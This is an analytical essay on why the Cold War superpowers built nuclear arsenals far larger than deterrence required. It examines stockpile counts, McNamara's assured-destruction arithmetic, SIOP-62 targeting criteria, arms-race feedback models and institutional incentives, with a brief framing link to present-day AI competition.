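# Why technology races produce more capability than safety or deterrence requires

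## What counts as excess

In the nuclear arms race of the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union each built tens of thousands of nuclear weapons. Several senior American officials at the time thought a few hundred would keep the other side from attacking. Historians, strategists and former officials disagree about why the two countries built so many more, and some deny that they built too many. Governments and companies now compete to build advanced artificial intelligence, and a similar competition could follow in molecular manufacturing, a proposed way of making products with machines that place molecules with atomic precision. Understanding what drove the nuclear build-up would help predict whether these competitors will also build more than they need.

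### The size of the arsenals

The American stockpile peaked at 31,255 warheads at the end of fiscal year 1967, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2024). This is a declassified official count, so it takes precedence over outside estimates such as the Carnegie Endowment's (2005) figure of 31,700 for 1966. The official count includes inactive warheads, which are kept in depots with some components removed, but excludes retired warheads awaiting dismantlement.

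The Soviet peak came nineteen years later and is less certain. The Carnegie Endowment put it at over 40,700 warheads in 1986. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Arsenal Was Larger Than U.S. Thought* reported that Viktor Mikhailov, who ran Russia's atomic energy ministry after the Soviet collapse, put it at 45,000, or 12,000 more than outsiders had generally believed. The two figures probably count different things. A chart note in Brookings' *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-1996* estimates that 4,277 Soviet warheads were inactive but still intact in 1986. The chart leaves them out, and adding them to 40,700 gives 44,977, close to Mikhailov's figure.

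Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025), in *Status of World Nuclear Forces*, estimate that the world's nuclear warheads peaked at about 70,300 in 1986. The total has since fallen by more than four fifths. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, count 12,187 warheads in January 2026, of which about 9,745 are in military stockpiles and the rest are retired. The United States and the Soviet Union produced more warheads than even the peak total shows, because both kept scrapping old ones while they built new ones. Kristensen and Norris (2013), in *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945–2013*, calculate that the world has built more than 125,000 warheads since 1945. The United States built 53 percent of them, the Soviet Union and Russia 44 percent, and the other seven nuclear states 3 percent between them.

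A warhead count is only a rough measure of what an arsenal can do. Our World in Data's *Nuclear Weapons* points out that warheads differ in explosive power and that no country can fire all of its warheads at once. It also gives an estimate of the explosive power that nuclear states could deliver in a first strike. That estimate peaks above 15,000 megatons in the early 1980s (one megaton is the energy of a million tons of TNT). The American warhead count had peaked about fifteen years earlier, in 1967, so its later decline is poor evidence that the danger was also falling.

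### What officials thought would be enough

Deterrence means preventing an attack by making the attacker expect unacceptable harm. A state that wants only deterrence needs just enough weapons to threaten that harm. Brookings' *How Much Was Enough*, part of a 1998 project on the cost of American nuclear weapons, collects official views on how many weapons that required. The table below puts some of these views beside the U.S. Department of Energy count for the same year. The yearly figures in the department's document start in 1962.

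| Official | Year | Figure | US stockpile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adm. Arleigh Burke, head of the US Navy | 1957 | 232 warheads to destroy the Soviet Union | 25,540 (1962) |
| Gen. Maxwell Taylor | 1960 | "a few hundred" missiles | 25,540 (1962) |
| Robert McNamara, secretary of defense | 1964 | 400 equivalent megatons | 29,463 |
| President Jimmy Carter | 1977 | 200 to 250 missiles and bombers on each side, or at most 2,000 US warheads | 25,542 |
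| Harold Brown, former secretary of defense | 1990 | 1,000 warheads | 21,392 |

These figures need some qualification. Carter was asking the Defense Department about mutual cuts, not claiming that 2,000 warheads would deter. Brown had left office by the time he called 1,000 warheads "a very stable deterrent", and Burke was arguing for submarines that his own service would operate. Other proposals were higher. Thomas Reed, a former secretary of the Air Force, co-authored a report for US Strategic Command that called for cutting the long-range arsenal to about 5,000 weapons, give or take a fifth. In 1995 the National Security Council proposed 2,500, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff rejected even that as a ceiling. All of the estimates are also American judgments of what would deter Moscow, so applying them to the Soviet arsenal means judging it by an American standard.

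The columns also cover different weapons. The officials were talking about strategic weapons, which could reach the other country's homeland, while the stockpile figures include short-range weapons for use on or near a battlefield. Brookings estimates these non-strategic weapons at 39,958 for the United States and 35,000 for the Soviet Union and Russia. The American figure is larger than the country's total stockpile ever was, so it presumably counts every such weapon built over the decades. If so, and using Kristensen and Norris's production totals of about 66,500 and 55,000, more than half of the weapons each country built were never meant for the mission whose requirements Burke and McNamara were estimating. Counting only strategic weapons would narrow the gap between the columns but not close it.

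McNamara's unit, the equivalent megaton, weights warheads by the area they destroy. The radius of destruction from a blast grows roughly with the cube root of the yield, and the area grows with the square of the radius, so a warhead with a yield of Y megatons counts as Y^(2/3) equivalent megatons. A one-megaton warhead counts as 1. An eight-megaton bomb counts as only 4, because much of its energy goes into destroying the centre of the target several times over. Small warheads count for more than their yield. The full nominal load of one Poseidon submarine missile is ten 40-kiloton warheads, according to Atomic Archive's *The Effects of Nuclear War*, a study by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment. Their combined yield is 0.4 megatons, but they count as about 1.2 equivalent megatons.

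### McNamara's standard

A second strike is retaliation with the forces that survive an enemy's first attack. McNamara called his planning standard assured destruction, meaning the ability to destroy a set share of the attacker's population and industry in a second strike. His department settled on 20 to 25 percent of the Soviet population and 50 percent of Soviet industry.

Alain Enthoven and K. Wayne Smith, who worked in the Pentagon's Systems Analysis Office in the 1960s, later published the calculations behind this, and the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* on their book summarizes them. If 100 warheads of one equivalent megaton each reached their targets, they would kill about 37 million people, or 15 percent of the Soviet population, and destroy 59 percent of industrial capacity. Two hundred would kill 21 percent of the population and destroy 72 percent of industrial capacity.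 Beyond that, the additional damage per dollar would fall sharply.

Damage levels off because people and factories cluster in cities. A planner who wants to do the most damage starts with the largest cities, so each further warhead goes to a smaller place. The first hundred warheads kill an average of about 370,000 people each, and the second hundred about 150,000 each. The drop is steeper for industry, from 59 percentage points for the first hundred to 13 for the second. A hundred delivered warheads therefore more than meet the industrial half of the standard, but the population half requires about 200, and even that only just clears the lower end of the range.

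Enthoven and Smith themselves described the percentages as a judgment that the secretary of defense reached and that the president and Congress accepted. Nobody had found that Soviet leaders would risk losing 15 percent of their people but not 21 percent, and it's hard to see what study could have found it. The percentages also changed. Michael Krepon, who co-founded the Stimson Center, a security research institute, recounts in Arms Control Wonk's *Assured Destruction* (2011) that McNamara began with 25 to 30 percent of the population and two thirds of industry, and later lowered both. Under the earlier version, 200 delivered warheads would have met the industrial test but failed the population test. So whether 200 is "enough" depends on a change of a few percentage points in a figure set by judgment.

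The calculation may also err in the other direction. Arms Control Wonk notes that McNamara's percentages referred to deaths from immediate effects. A Soviet leader weighing an attack would presumably also have considered fallout, disease, hunger and the collapse of the state. One can argue for a requirement well below 200 if the prospect of losing Moscow and Leningrad would have been enough to deter an attack. But if Soviet leaders cared more about the survival of the army and the party than about city dwellers, one can argue that threatening cities would not have deterred them, however many were at risk, and that the weapons should be aimed at other targets.

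### From delivered warheads to a stockpile

Two hundred is the number that must arrive. The number a country has to own is larger, because an enemy's first strike would destroy some weapons, others would fail, and defenses would stop a few more. The calculation is a single division:

```
stockpile = delivered / (share surviving × share working × share penetrating)
```

If half the force survives the first strike, 80 percent of the surviving weapons work, and 80 percent of those get through the defenses, the fraction delivered is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.32. A country that wants to deliver 200 warheads therefore has to own 200 / 0.32 = 625. If only a tenth of the force survives and the other rates stay the same, the fraction delivered drops to 0.064 and the requirement rises to 3,125. These rates are illustrative, and each warhead is one equivalent megaton. The table also covers McNamara's figure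 of 400 and a much worse case for survival.

| Share surviving | To deliver 200 | To deliver 400 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 625 | 1,250 |
| 10 percent | 3,125 | 6,250 |
| 1 percent | 31,250 | 62,500 |

Survival affects the requirement far more than the other two factors because it can vary much more. If every weapon worked and faced no defenses, the requirement in the first case would fall from 625 to 400. If the share of weapons that work and the share that get past defenses each fell from 80 to 60 percent, it would rise to about 1,100. But a surprise attack can destroy almost all missiles in known places, while almost all submarines hidden at sea can survive one, so the requirement can vary by thousands.

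Even if only one weapon in ten survived an attack, the stockpile required would be a tenth the size of the American one in 1967. For a planner who needs to deliver 200 warheads to require a stockpile of 31,255, the planner has to assume that an attack would destroy 99 of every 100 weapons before they could leave the ground. A planner who needs to deliver 400 would still have to assume a loss of 98.

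Burke reasoned the same way when planning a real force. He believed that 232 warheads would destroy the Soviet Union, and 15 Polaris submarines could have carried them, at 16 single-warhead missiles per boat. But he wanted 45 submarines, with 29 always deployed, so that enough would survive a Soviet attack, as Brookings explains. Those 45 boats would carry 720 missiles, and applying the rates from the first case above to his 232 warheads gives 725. Nobody knows whether Burke used those rates, so the match may be a coincidence, but it suggests that a planner could allow generously for losses and still need only hundreds of warheads.

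A critic of small forces can reasonably reply that the formula gives an average, and that a government betting its existence will want better odds. If each weapon survives, works and penetrates independently of the others, the extra margin needed is small. In the first case, about 690 weapons instead of 625 give a 95 percent chance that at least 200 arrive. But failures may not be independent. A hidden defect could disable every warhead of one design, or an enemy could learn to track submarines. Buying more of the same weapon helps little against that kind of failure. The usual remedy is to own several kinds of force with different weaknesses, each perhaps big enough to do the job alone, which can multiply a requirement by two or three, but not by fifty.

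The Office of Technology Assessment study includes something like this remedy. Its analysts assumed that a Soviet first strike had destroyed most American land-based missiles. The retaliation, mainly from bombers and submarines, would still destroy 70 to 80 percent of the Soviet Union's economic worth, according to the text at Atomic Archive. This attack covers military targets as well as cities and uses far more than 200 warheads, so it doesn't test the low estimates directly. The scenario is better evidence on survival, because the United States could still carry out a second strike after losing most of one kind of force.

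### Excess beyond which need?

Excess capability means capability beyond some minimal need. There are at least three such needs, and people who argue about excess often have different ones in mind.

So far, excess has meant more weapons than deterrence requires. One can calculate this excess by specifying how much damage would deter an enemy and what share of the weapons would survive an attack. If deterrence requires 200 delivered warheads, the American stockpile of 1967 was fifty times the requirement if half the weapons would survive, and ten times if only a tenth would. Both ratios are somewhat too high because the stockpile included battlefield weapons.

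Capability also exceeds what safety requires when further weapons make their owner more likely to suffer a catastrophe. Safety depends on avoiding accidents and unintended wars as well as deterring attacks, and more weapons can make those accidents and wars more likely. Our World in Data lists more than a dozen occasions since 1945 when nuclear weapons were nearly used, some of them by accident. The same page estimates that the effects of nuclear weapons on agriculture could kill billions of people, and a country that fired enough of them to cause such a famine would suffer from it too.

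A rival's response can also undo the gain. Strategists call this the security dilemma, in which steps that one state takes for its own safety make its rival less safe. By the division above, if one side's new missiles cut the other side's survival rate from a half to a tenth, the other side needs 3,125 warheads instead of 625, and the additional warheads threaten the first side's forces. No one has drawn a curve for safety like the one that McNamara's analysts drew for destruction, so it is much harder to say where excess over what safety requires begins. It need not begin at the same point as excess over deterrence. A state whose missiles are easy to destroy may need more of them to deter an attack and still be in more danger for owning them, because in a crisis both sides have a reason to fire first.

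Finally, an arsenal can exceed any use its owner has for it. This is the hardest claim to establish, because officials never saw deterring an attack on the homeland as the arsenal's only job. Another was counterforce, which means targeting the enemy's military forces, especially its nuclear weapons, rather than its cities. Its main purpose is damage limitation, or reducing the harm an enemy can do by destroying its weapons before launch or stopping them in flight. The curve for cities and factories doesn't apply to this mission, because the number of targets depends on how many weapons the enemy has. McNamara briefly considered damage limitation. Arms Control Wonk describes the problem with it: the requirement had no upper limit, because the Soviet Union could be expected to answer each addition to the American force by creating more targets.

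Someone can accept every number in the previous section and still argue that the extra weapons had some use. Much of the disagreement is about whether either superpower could escape mutual vulnerability, a state in which each side can destroy the other even after being struck first. If neither could, then thousands of counterforce weapons added very little, because the few hundred warheads they missed would be enough to wreck the attacker's country. But the weapons had some value if a large, accurate force could have cut American deaths substantially, or if Soviet leaders believed it could. The question then is whether that value justified their price and risks.

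### Four explanations

The explanations for the build-up fall into four groups.

- Military planners listed targets and set a required probability of destroying each one, so the number of weapons followed from the length of the list (the first unified American war plan, of 1960, is the standard example) and had little to do with what would deter.
- The armed services, weapons laboratories, contractors and politicians who decided on the weapons, or advised on them, gained from having more, which may be how the United States came to have 1,000 Minuteman missiles.
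- Each government feared what the other had or might soon have, and built against the worst case.
- The additional weapons did something that a small force could not do, such as limiting damage in a war, protecting allies or strengthening the owner's hand in a crisis.

Only the last of these is a claim that the weapons were not excess in the most demanding sense. The other three explain why a country might build more than it needs, and they can all be true together. In the Arms Control Wonk essay, Krepon gives most of these explanations for the Soviet Union alone, mentioning paranoia, domestic and bureaucratic interests, and American hawks' suspicion that the Kremlin planned to fight and win a nuclear war. He doesn't choose between them. Evidence from two countries that built enormous arsenals may not be enough to choose, since every explanation predicts that outcome. The other seven nuclear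 states are more informative, because they also had planners, arms industries and enemies, yet Kristensen and colleagues write that none of them currently sees a need for more than a few hundred weapons.

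## Targets as the source of the numbers

Planners asked for thousands of weapons because their task was to destroy the forces that could attack the United States before an enemy could use them, along with the headquarters and industry behind those forces. They were not trying to work out how much damage would deter Moscow, so a planner could agree that 200 warheads would wreck the Soviet Union and still ask for 3,000.

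### The planners' case

If deterrence fails, a government that has prepared only to destroy cities cannot protect its own people. *Objectives of the United States Military Posture*, a memorandum from RAND, a research institute that advised the Air Force, says that limiting damage would also help end the war on the best terms available. Bombers from any Soviet base left standing might destroy several American cities. General Nathan Twining, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, argued in 1959 that winning a general war mattered so much that "any error in judgment should be on the safe side". Burr (2004) quotes him in *The Creation of SIOP-62* from a declassified document collected by the National Security Archive, a research organisation in Washington.

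The weapons of the time were also unreliable, as Phil Walton, a retired Air Force captain, pointed out in a reader's comment on Unredacted's *U.S. War Plans Would Kill an Estimated 108 Million Soviets* (2011). Walton worked in the 1970s at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the Air Force's long-range bombers and missiles. He wrote that in 1961 only 40 to 45 percent of B-52 bombers and well under half of the early Atlas and Titan missiles were on alert, so planners had to aim several weapons from different places at any important target. He thought only people who knew little about nuclear planning would call this overkill. His figures are second-hand because he joined SAC years after 1961, but the planners did work in the way he describes.

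### From installations to weapons

General Lyman Lemnitzer, Twining's successor, explained the procedure to President Kennedy in September 1961. The text of his briefing, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *The JCS Single Integrated Operational Plan—1962 (SIOP-62)* (1961), describes the first plan to combine the nuclear attacks of all the American services. A joint staff at SAC's headquarters in Omaha wrote the plan in 1960, and it took effect in April 1961. The staff worked in four steps.

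1. They listed installations worth attacking. They started with more than 80,000 potential targets in a file called the Bombing Encyclopedia and cut these to 3,729.
2. They grouped neighbouring installations, such as an airfield and a nearby depot, so that one explosion could destroy several. This reduced the 3,729 installations to 1,060 aim points.
3. They set a damage expectancy for each aim point, meaning the probability that the target suffers the required level of damage.
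4. They added weapons to each aim point until the calculated probability reached the required one.

The third step involved two requirements, one for damage and one for delivery. From partly censored documents, Burr infers that planners probably wanted a 90 percent chance of each of three results: severe damage to nuclear forces, moderate damage to command centres, and the destruction of half the industrial floor space in a targeted city. The delivery requirement was at least a 75 percent chance that the necessary weapons would reach the point where a bomber releases its bombs.

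Both requirements lead to the same arithmetic. If each weapon succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then n weapons give:

```
chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^n
```

Suppose each weapon succeeds half the time.

| Required probability | Weapons per aim point | Probability achieved |
|---|---|---|
| 75 percent | 2 | 75.0 percent |
| 90 percent | 4 | 93.8 percent |
| 95 percent | 5 | 96.9 percent |
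| 97 percent | 6 | 98.4 percent |
| 99 percent | 7 | 99.2 percent |

Each weapon aimed at a target halves the chance that the target survives, so each one adds half as much as the one before it. With 1,000 targets, going from four weapons per target to six takes 2,000 more weapons and destroys, on average, 47 more targets.

Herbert York, the Pentagon's director of research, made a version of this point to the new defense secretary, Robert McNamara, when McNamara visited Omaha in February 1961. According to Burr, York said that lowering the required probability of severe damage from 90 to 70 percent would halve the force, and raising it to 99 percent would double it. Apart from rounding, the formula gives almost exactly these ratios whatever the value of p. A 99 percent requirement takes twice as many weapons as a 90 percent requirement because the failure rate it allows, one in a hundred,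 is the square of one in ten. A 70 percent requirement takes 52 percent as many weapons as a 90 percent requirement. The choice between 70 and 99 percent could therefore change the size of the force almost fourfold with the same enemy, target list and weapons.

The number of weapons required also depends on p, the assumed chance that each one succeeds. A 90 percent requirement takes four weapons if p is 0.5 but three if it is 0.6. Planners calculated p by multiplying many separate estimates, so three estimates that were each 6 percent too low could reduce it from 0.6 to 0.5. Strategic Air Command's *History of the Joint Strategic Target Planning Staff* (1964) records the arguments over these estimates during work on the next plan. SAC's representatives usually wanted the more pessimistic figure. They proposed assuming that 5 percent of missile warheads would fail to explode, while a committee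 proposed 2.7 percent. General Thomas Power, who headed both SAC and the joint staff, chose 2.7 percent. He also halved the rate at which planners assumed unknown defenses would shoot down aircraft. So he did not always choose the assumption that called for the most weapons, although in a dispute about bad weather he said it was better to err on the side of pessimism.

In Omaha, McNamara noticed a side effect of this kind of insurance. If planners aim four weapons at a target to be confident that one arrives, more than one will probably arrive. If each weapon has an even chance of getting through, two arrive on average, and the chance of at least two is 69 percent. McNamara thought the resulting fallout could be "fantastic".

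### When the rival's weapons are the targets

So far the list of targets has stayed the same length. But if the list includes the rival's nuclear weapons, it grows whenever the rival builds more, and the rival's planners may be keeping a similar list. Suppose each side needs 300 weapons for cities and other fixed targets, plus k weapons for every weapon the other side has:

```
A = 300 + k × B
B = 300 + k × A
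```

If k is one half, both sides settle at 600 weapons, because 300 plus half of 600 is 600. If k is 2, no pair of arsenals satisfies both sides, since each would have to be more than twice as large as the other. The table shows what happens if both start with 300 weapons and repeatedly build what the other's last total seems to require.

| Round | k = ½ | k = 1 | k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 300 | 300 | 300 |
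| 1 | 450 | 600 | 900 |
| 2 | 525 | 900 | 2,100 |
| 3 | 563 | 1,200 | 4,500 |
| 4 | 581 | 1,500 | 9,300 |
| Settles at | 600 | never | never |

Ivan Oelrich, an arms control analyst, described the middle case. Foreign Policy In Focus' *The Arms Race Was Fed by More Than Just the Need for* quotes him arguing that once weapons became targets, each side needed as many as the other had, plus more for cities, so the race had no end. His conclusion holds when k is 1 or more. When k is below 1, the race ends, though it may do so at a high level. With k at 0.9, both sides stop at 3,000 weapons, ten times what they need for fixed targets.

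The value of k, the number of weapons an attacker adds for each rival weapon, depends on the damage requirement and on how the rival bases its weapons. If the attacker assigns four weapons to each aim point, an airfield that holds 20 bombs adds 4 to its requirement, so k is 0.2. Twenty single-warhead missiles in separate silos add 80, so k is 4. A submarine that nobody can find adds nothing. Oelrich (2012), in *The next step in arms control*, therefore wants both countries to give up counterforce and make their weapons nearly invulnerable. He thinks a small number would then deter any attacker.

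The equations leave out budgets and assume that each side responds fully to the other, but people still use this reasoning. An article in War on the Rocks argues that an American build-up would lead China and Russia to expand, and that counterforce targeting would then require a further American increase. *Proceedings November 2023* (2024), from the American think tank NIPP, quotes two writers who call counterforce-only planning "a recipe for large nuclear requirements" and would permit threats to cities instead. NIPP rejects that alternative as a return to Cold War thinking. The choice of targets can change the number of warheads required by a large factor. In *Deterrence and Nuclear Targeting in the 21st Century*, Heinrichs and Spring (2012) derive a need for 2,700 to 3,000 deployed warheads from their targeting policy, when the Obama administration was reportedly considering 300 to 1,100.

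The feedback probably explains little about SIOP-62, though. In October 1960 the Omaha staff did not know where the Soviet Union was basing its long-range missiles, so they could not target the bases. According to Burr, most of the alert force's targets were bomber bases, headquarters, nuclear depots and air defenses.

### What the first plan would have done

If the United States had launched all of SIOP-62 pre-emptively, on warning of a Soviet attack, it would have sent 3,240 weapons to 1,060 aim points, or about three per aim point. The alert force, which was supposed to retaliate after a surprise attack, had 1,706 weapons for 725 aim points, or about 2.4 per aim point.

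When McNamara asked how many weapons the planners' criteria would assign to a city like Hiroshima or Nagasaki, the answer was three, of 80 kilotons each. Burr notes that the United States bombed Nagasaki with a single 22-kiloton weapon. The three weapons have 11 times that yield and, measured in equivalent megatons, about seven times the destructive area. Even if only one arrived, it would destroy 2.4 times the area that the 1945 bomb did. The risk of failure can therefore explain why planners wanted three weapons, but not why each was so much larger than the one that had already destroyed the city.

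Unredacted reports the Joint Chiefs' estimates from June 1961. The full attack would have killed about 108 million of the Soviet Union's 217 million people, and the alert force alone about 80 million, or 37 percent. McNamara later set assured destruction at 20 to 25 percent of the population, so SIOP-62 far exceeded what deterrence required by his standard, even though it was aimed mostly at military targets. It still fell well short of the task that planners gave as the reason for its size, since the same document estimated that even a pre-emptive attack would severely damage only 42 percent of the Soviet Union's strategic attack forces.

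### Leaving out fire

Planners calculated damage from blast and ignored fire. In *Whole World on Fire* (2004), Stanford researcher Lynn Eden traces this habit to the years before the Second World War, when American planners wanted to destroy particular buildings with precise bombing, which relied on blast. They kept this approach even after fires did enormous damage in Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and organisational resistance slowed later attempts to model fire.

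A planner who ignores fire underestimates the damage each weapon does and asks for more weapons. If fire extended the radius of destruction by 40 percent, the area destroyed would roughly double, and half as many weapons could destroy the same part of a city. But fire makes no difference to the extra weapons planners add in case others never arrive, and it does little to targets built to withstand blast. Only about 151 of SIOP-62's 1,060 aim points were urban-industrial, though aircraft and depots also burn. Ignoring fire probably inflated the number of weapons required for cities more than it inflated the total.

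Physicist Peter Zimmerman (2005) disputed the book in a review also titled *Whole World on Fire*. He wrote that nobody could reliably calculate mass fires until the 1980s, and he accused Eden of alleging a conspiracy to hide their effects. Eden (2005) replied in *Book Review on Fire* that she had argued against explaining the omission of fire by organisational interests, and that her subject was entrenched ways of thinking. Zimmerman conceded some truth in the claim that planners set requirements by blast. A blast specialist, in a letter in Physics Today's *Book Review on Fire*, went further and agreed that early targeting might have been different if scientists had studied fire as hard as blast.

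Zimmerman has a point about the missing calculations, since a planner who must guarantee damage can't count on an effect that nobody can predict. Another letter in Physics Today cites a vice admiral who regarded fire as "gravy". But treating an uncertain effect as zero always errs towards more weapons. Senior Army and Navy officers noticed the omission and asked for fire and radiation to be counted as soon as they saw SIOP-62.

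### The objections

President Eisenhower had been uneasy since November 1958, when officials briefed him on a study of a retaliatory attack that put a weapon on every Soviet city of more than 25,000 people. He said there was a limit to the devastation people could endure, and asked which targets would paralyse the Soviet Union most economically. The resulting study compared attacks on military targets alone, on cities and industry alone, and on a mix of both. It recommended the mix, and in February 1960 Eisenhower approved that as the basis for planning.

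That November Eisenhower sent his science adviser, George Kistiakowsky, to Omaha. Kistiakowsky thought SIOP-62 was the best plan anyone could have produced in the time available and recommended putting it into effect. But he suspected that the damage criteria led to overkill and to unjustified demands for more forces. He also questioned sending five weapons against a military target in retaliation, perhaps, Burr suggests, because an airfield might be empty by then. After hearing his report, Eisenhower, who had two months left in office, told an aide that the plan "frighten[ed] the devil out of me" and said he wanted to reduce it to what deterrence required.

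The Army and Navy competed with the Air Force for money, so they had their own reasons to object, but their criticisms were specific. Admiral Arleigh Burke called the required assurance excessive, citing 202 aim points that required 97 percent. If each weapon had an even chance of success, lowering that to 90 percent would save two weapons per aim point, or 404, an eighth of the plan. (Planners later cut the 97 percent group to seven targets and assigned 95 percent to 215 others.) Burke also complained that planners gave no credit for a weapon that missed its target, although it would still kill many people. Admiral Harry Felt, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, worried that fallout would endanger the United States and its allies. The Army's chief of staff, General George Decker, wrote that SIOP-62 reflected what the available forces could do, and he wanted planners to start from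 more precise objectives.

A Defense Atomic Support Agency study found that the alert force met the specified level of damage to industry without greatly exceeding it. This counters the charge that planners had ignored their instructions, but it doesn't address Kistiakowsky and Burke's objection that the instructions themselves demanded too much.

### What SIOP-63 changed

McNamara wanted choices other than one enormous attack. In September 1961, Taylor passed on questions for General Power about alleged weaknesses of SIOP-62, including the difficulty of leaving out planned targets without causing dangerous confusion (*Memorandum from Gen. Taylor to Gen. Lemnitzer, September 19*). The Joint Chiefs issued new guidance the next month, and SIOP-63 took effect in August 1962.

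The new plan divided the attack into three tasks. The first covered nuclear forces, the second covered other military targets outside the main cities, and the third covered military, industrial and government targets inside them. The plan combined these tasks into five options, so a president could attack Soviet nuclear forces while holding back the weapons meant for cities. He could also spare China or individual countries in eastern Europe.

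Planners barely changed how they calculated the number of weapons. The guidance still called for a 90 percent expectation of severe damage to bomber bases, known missile sites and similar targets. According to the history of Strategic Air Command (SAC), representatives of the Atlantic and Pacific commands protested that the methods were those of SIOP-62. *New Evidence on the Origins of Overkill* (Burr, 2007) reports that planners assigned about 80 weapons to greater Moscow. The force grew slightly, from the 3,267 weapons in Lemnitzer's briefing to 3,419 in August 1962, with 3,711 expected by December. Flexibility may even have created a new reason to want more weapons, because a president who holds weapons back needs some that can survive in the meantime. SAC's historians noted that the United States had too few missiles to keep any as a protected reserve.

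### Which came first

The best-known account of how all this produced so many weapons is historian David Alan Rosenberg's *The Origins of Overkill* (1983), which uses Navy files that opened briefly in 1981. It treats SAC's growing power and independence as central. As Burr summarises it, intelligence estimates kept adding to the list of targets, and the Air Force used the longer list to support its demands for weapons. Eisenhower shared the other services' worries but could not stop the process. Rosenberg writes that Eisenhower came to see the plan as possibly "an engine generating escalating force requirements".

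In the planners' defence, Lemnitzer told Kennedy that they had matched the effort against each target to its worth, removed unplanned duplication, and were carrying out a policy based on a study and a presidential decision. Cutting 80,000 potential targets to 3,729 does suggest that they were selective. But if the targets had determined the number of weapons, planners should sometimes have had weapons left over. The Joint Chiefs of Staff text suggests that this did not happen. Planners gave a target to every weapon system due to enter service during the life of the plan, and they used the extra forces that would be ready if warning came early to "expand target coverage". The official minimum probability of delivery was 75 percent, but the average in the finished plan was 85 percent. If each weapon had an even chance of arriving, a target would need two weapons to reach 75 percent and three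 to reach 85 percent.

SIOP-62 alone doesn't prove that anyone bought weapons without a purpose, because any war plan has to assign targets to the forces that exist. That defense is harder to make for the SIOP-63 guidance, which set no maximum on damage and allowed planners to aim for more against some targets if they had the weapons. Under such a rule, planners can't use the target list to tell when they have enough weapons, because they can always raise the probability of damage they aim for or restore targets they left out.

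The order of events also counts against SIOP-62 as the cause. The United States already had 25,540 warheads in 1962, and the peak in 1967 was only 5,715 higher. Lemnitzer said that the growing stockpile had helped create the need for a single plan, because commanders around the world now had weapons and were planning to hit the same places. Earlier target lists are a more likely cause. Strategic Air Command's *Atomic Weapons Requirements Study for 1959* (1956) planned three years ahead and selected targets before choosing weapons and damage criteria, which is the order prescribed in the planners' account. The lists probably justified new weapons, which in turn made longer lists possible.

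Another version of the claim that weapons created targets is that improved accuracy did so. Oelrich, quoted by Foreign Policy In Focus, says that early missiles could hit only cities, and that better ones made the enemy's weapons an irresistible target. Sociologist MacKenzie, in *Nuclear War Planning and Strategies of Nuclear Coercion*, calls the belief that precise weapons drive strategy technological determinism. SIOP-62 is evidence against that belief, since about 800 of its roughly 1,000 aim points were already military in 1961, when bombers still carried most of the weapons. Planners chose counterforce before they had accurate missiles, though such missiles may have made it more attractive.

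Even if every aim point was necessary, the target lists in these plans explain only part of the arsenal. SIOP-63 committed 3,419 weapons, about 13 percent of the American stockpile in 1962. Some of the remaining weapons had other targets or were in reserve, since the 3,419 covers only the initial attack and leaves out forces that NATO's commander in Europe coordinated with the plan. But critics were already calling even a plan of this size overkill.

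## Institutions that gained from building more

The war plans for attacking the Soviet Union and its allies used only a small part of the American stockpile, so something else must explain much of the rest. One explanation is that the people who said how many weapons the country needed belonged to organisations that would grow if it built more. An Air Force general who asked for more missiles was also asking for more bases and promotions, and a factory director who took a large order kept his workforce. These people need not have been lying, since officers who have spent their careers flying bombers tend to believe that bombers are needed. Each organisation also gets the benefits of its own request, while everyone shares the cost.

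### Competing for the mission

In the 1950s a service with a nuclear mission could expect a larger share of the defense budget. Aircraft were at first the only way to deliver nuclear weapons, which left the Army at a disadvantage, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Army's Atomic Dilemma*. The Navy did better, and one of its assistant secretaries suggested that people might call the fleet "the nuclear reprisal force".

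Each service's idea of how many weapons were enough tended to suit the weapons it had. The Air Force wanted to target Soviet forces, which takes a large arsenal, while the Army and Navy leaned towards threatening cities, which takes a small one. General Maxwell Taylor, who thought a few hundred missiles would do, wrote a book full of complaints about the Army's shrinking share of the budget. In 1959 the Navy argued that being able to destroy 100 to 200 Soviet population centres was enough, and that the 45 Polaris submarines Burke wanted would provide nearly all the force required. This account comes from Air & Space Forces Magazine, which is published by the Air Force's own association and is critical of small arsenals, but the other services' positions are documented.

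The Army and Navy had a reason to argue for fewer weapons, as long as the cuts fell on the Air Force. Rivalry among the services still raised the total, because the government gave the Navy most of what it wanted without taking the nuclear mission away from the Air Force. The United States eventually bought 41 Polaris submarines, 1,054 land-based missiles and a large bomber force. Insurance against the failure of one kind of weapon could justify two or three forces of a few hundred weapons each, but the services were asking for thousands.

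Commanders also had little reason to conserve weapons they had already received. In 1955, the Joint Chiefs of Staff analysed regional commanders' emergency plans and found that the commanders expected to use most of their allocation in the first few days of a war. The Chiefs concluded that more of the stockpile should move to the bases where the commanders would need it.

### What secrecy hid

Outsiders who wanted a smaller stockpile did not know how large it was. Strategic Air Command produced only 22 copies of its 1956 study of the weapons it would need in 1959. When President Eisenhower authorised the transfer of weapons to the armed forces, he received letters with the numbers left out, and his aide General Andrew Goodpaster held a separate key that matched a number to each paragraph.

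This kind of secrecy favours growth, because most of the people who know the total work for organisations that want it to rise. But secrecy alone can't have been decisive. Eisenhower knew the numbers and still presided over most of the build-up. Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy held hearings on the stockpile in 1956 and 1957, and a Pentagon official gave the committee a breakdown of where the weapons were.

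The government also hid some parts of the arsenal better than others. The National Security Archive points out that anyone could find the number of Minuteman and Titan II missiles in public records, while the locations of nuclear weapons overseas were secret. Critics could therefore use real figures when they argued about long-range missiles. They knew much less about the short-range weapons in Europe and Asia, although such weapons probably made up more than half of all the warheads the United States built.

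### Keeping the plants busy

In the early 1970s the political scientist James Kurth described a "follow-on imperative". When a big aerospace contractor finished a major program, the government usually gave it another within a year or so, and the new weapon tended to resemble the old one. Lockheed built the Polaris missile, then Poseidon, then Trident. If a production line closes, its engineers find other jobs and reopening it is expensive, so officials can see an idle plant as a loss to national defense. Members of Congress can see it as a loss to their districts, where the workers vote.

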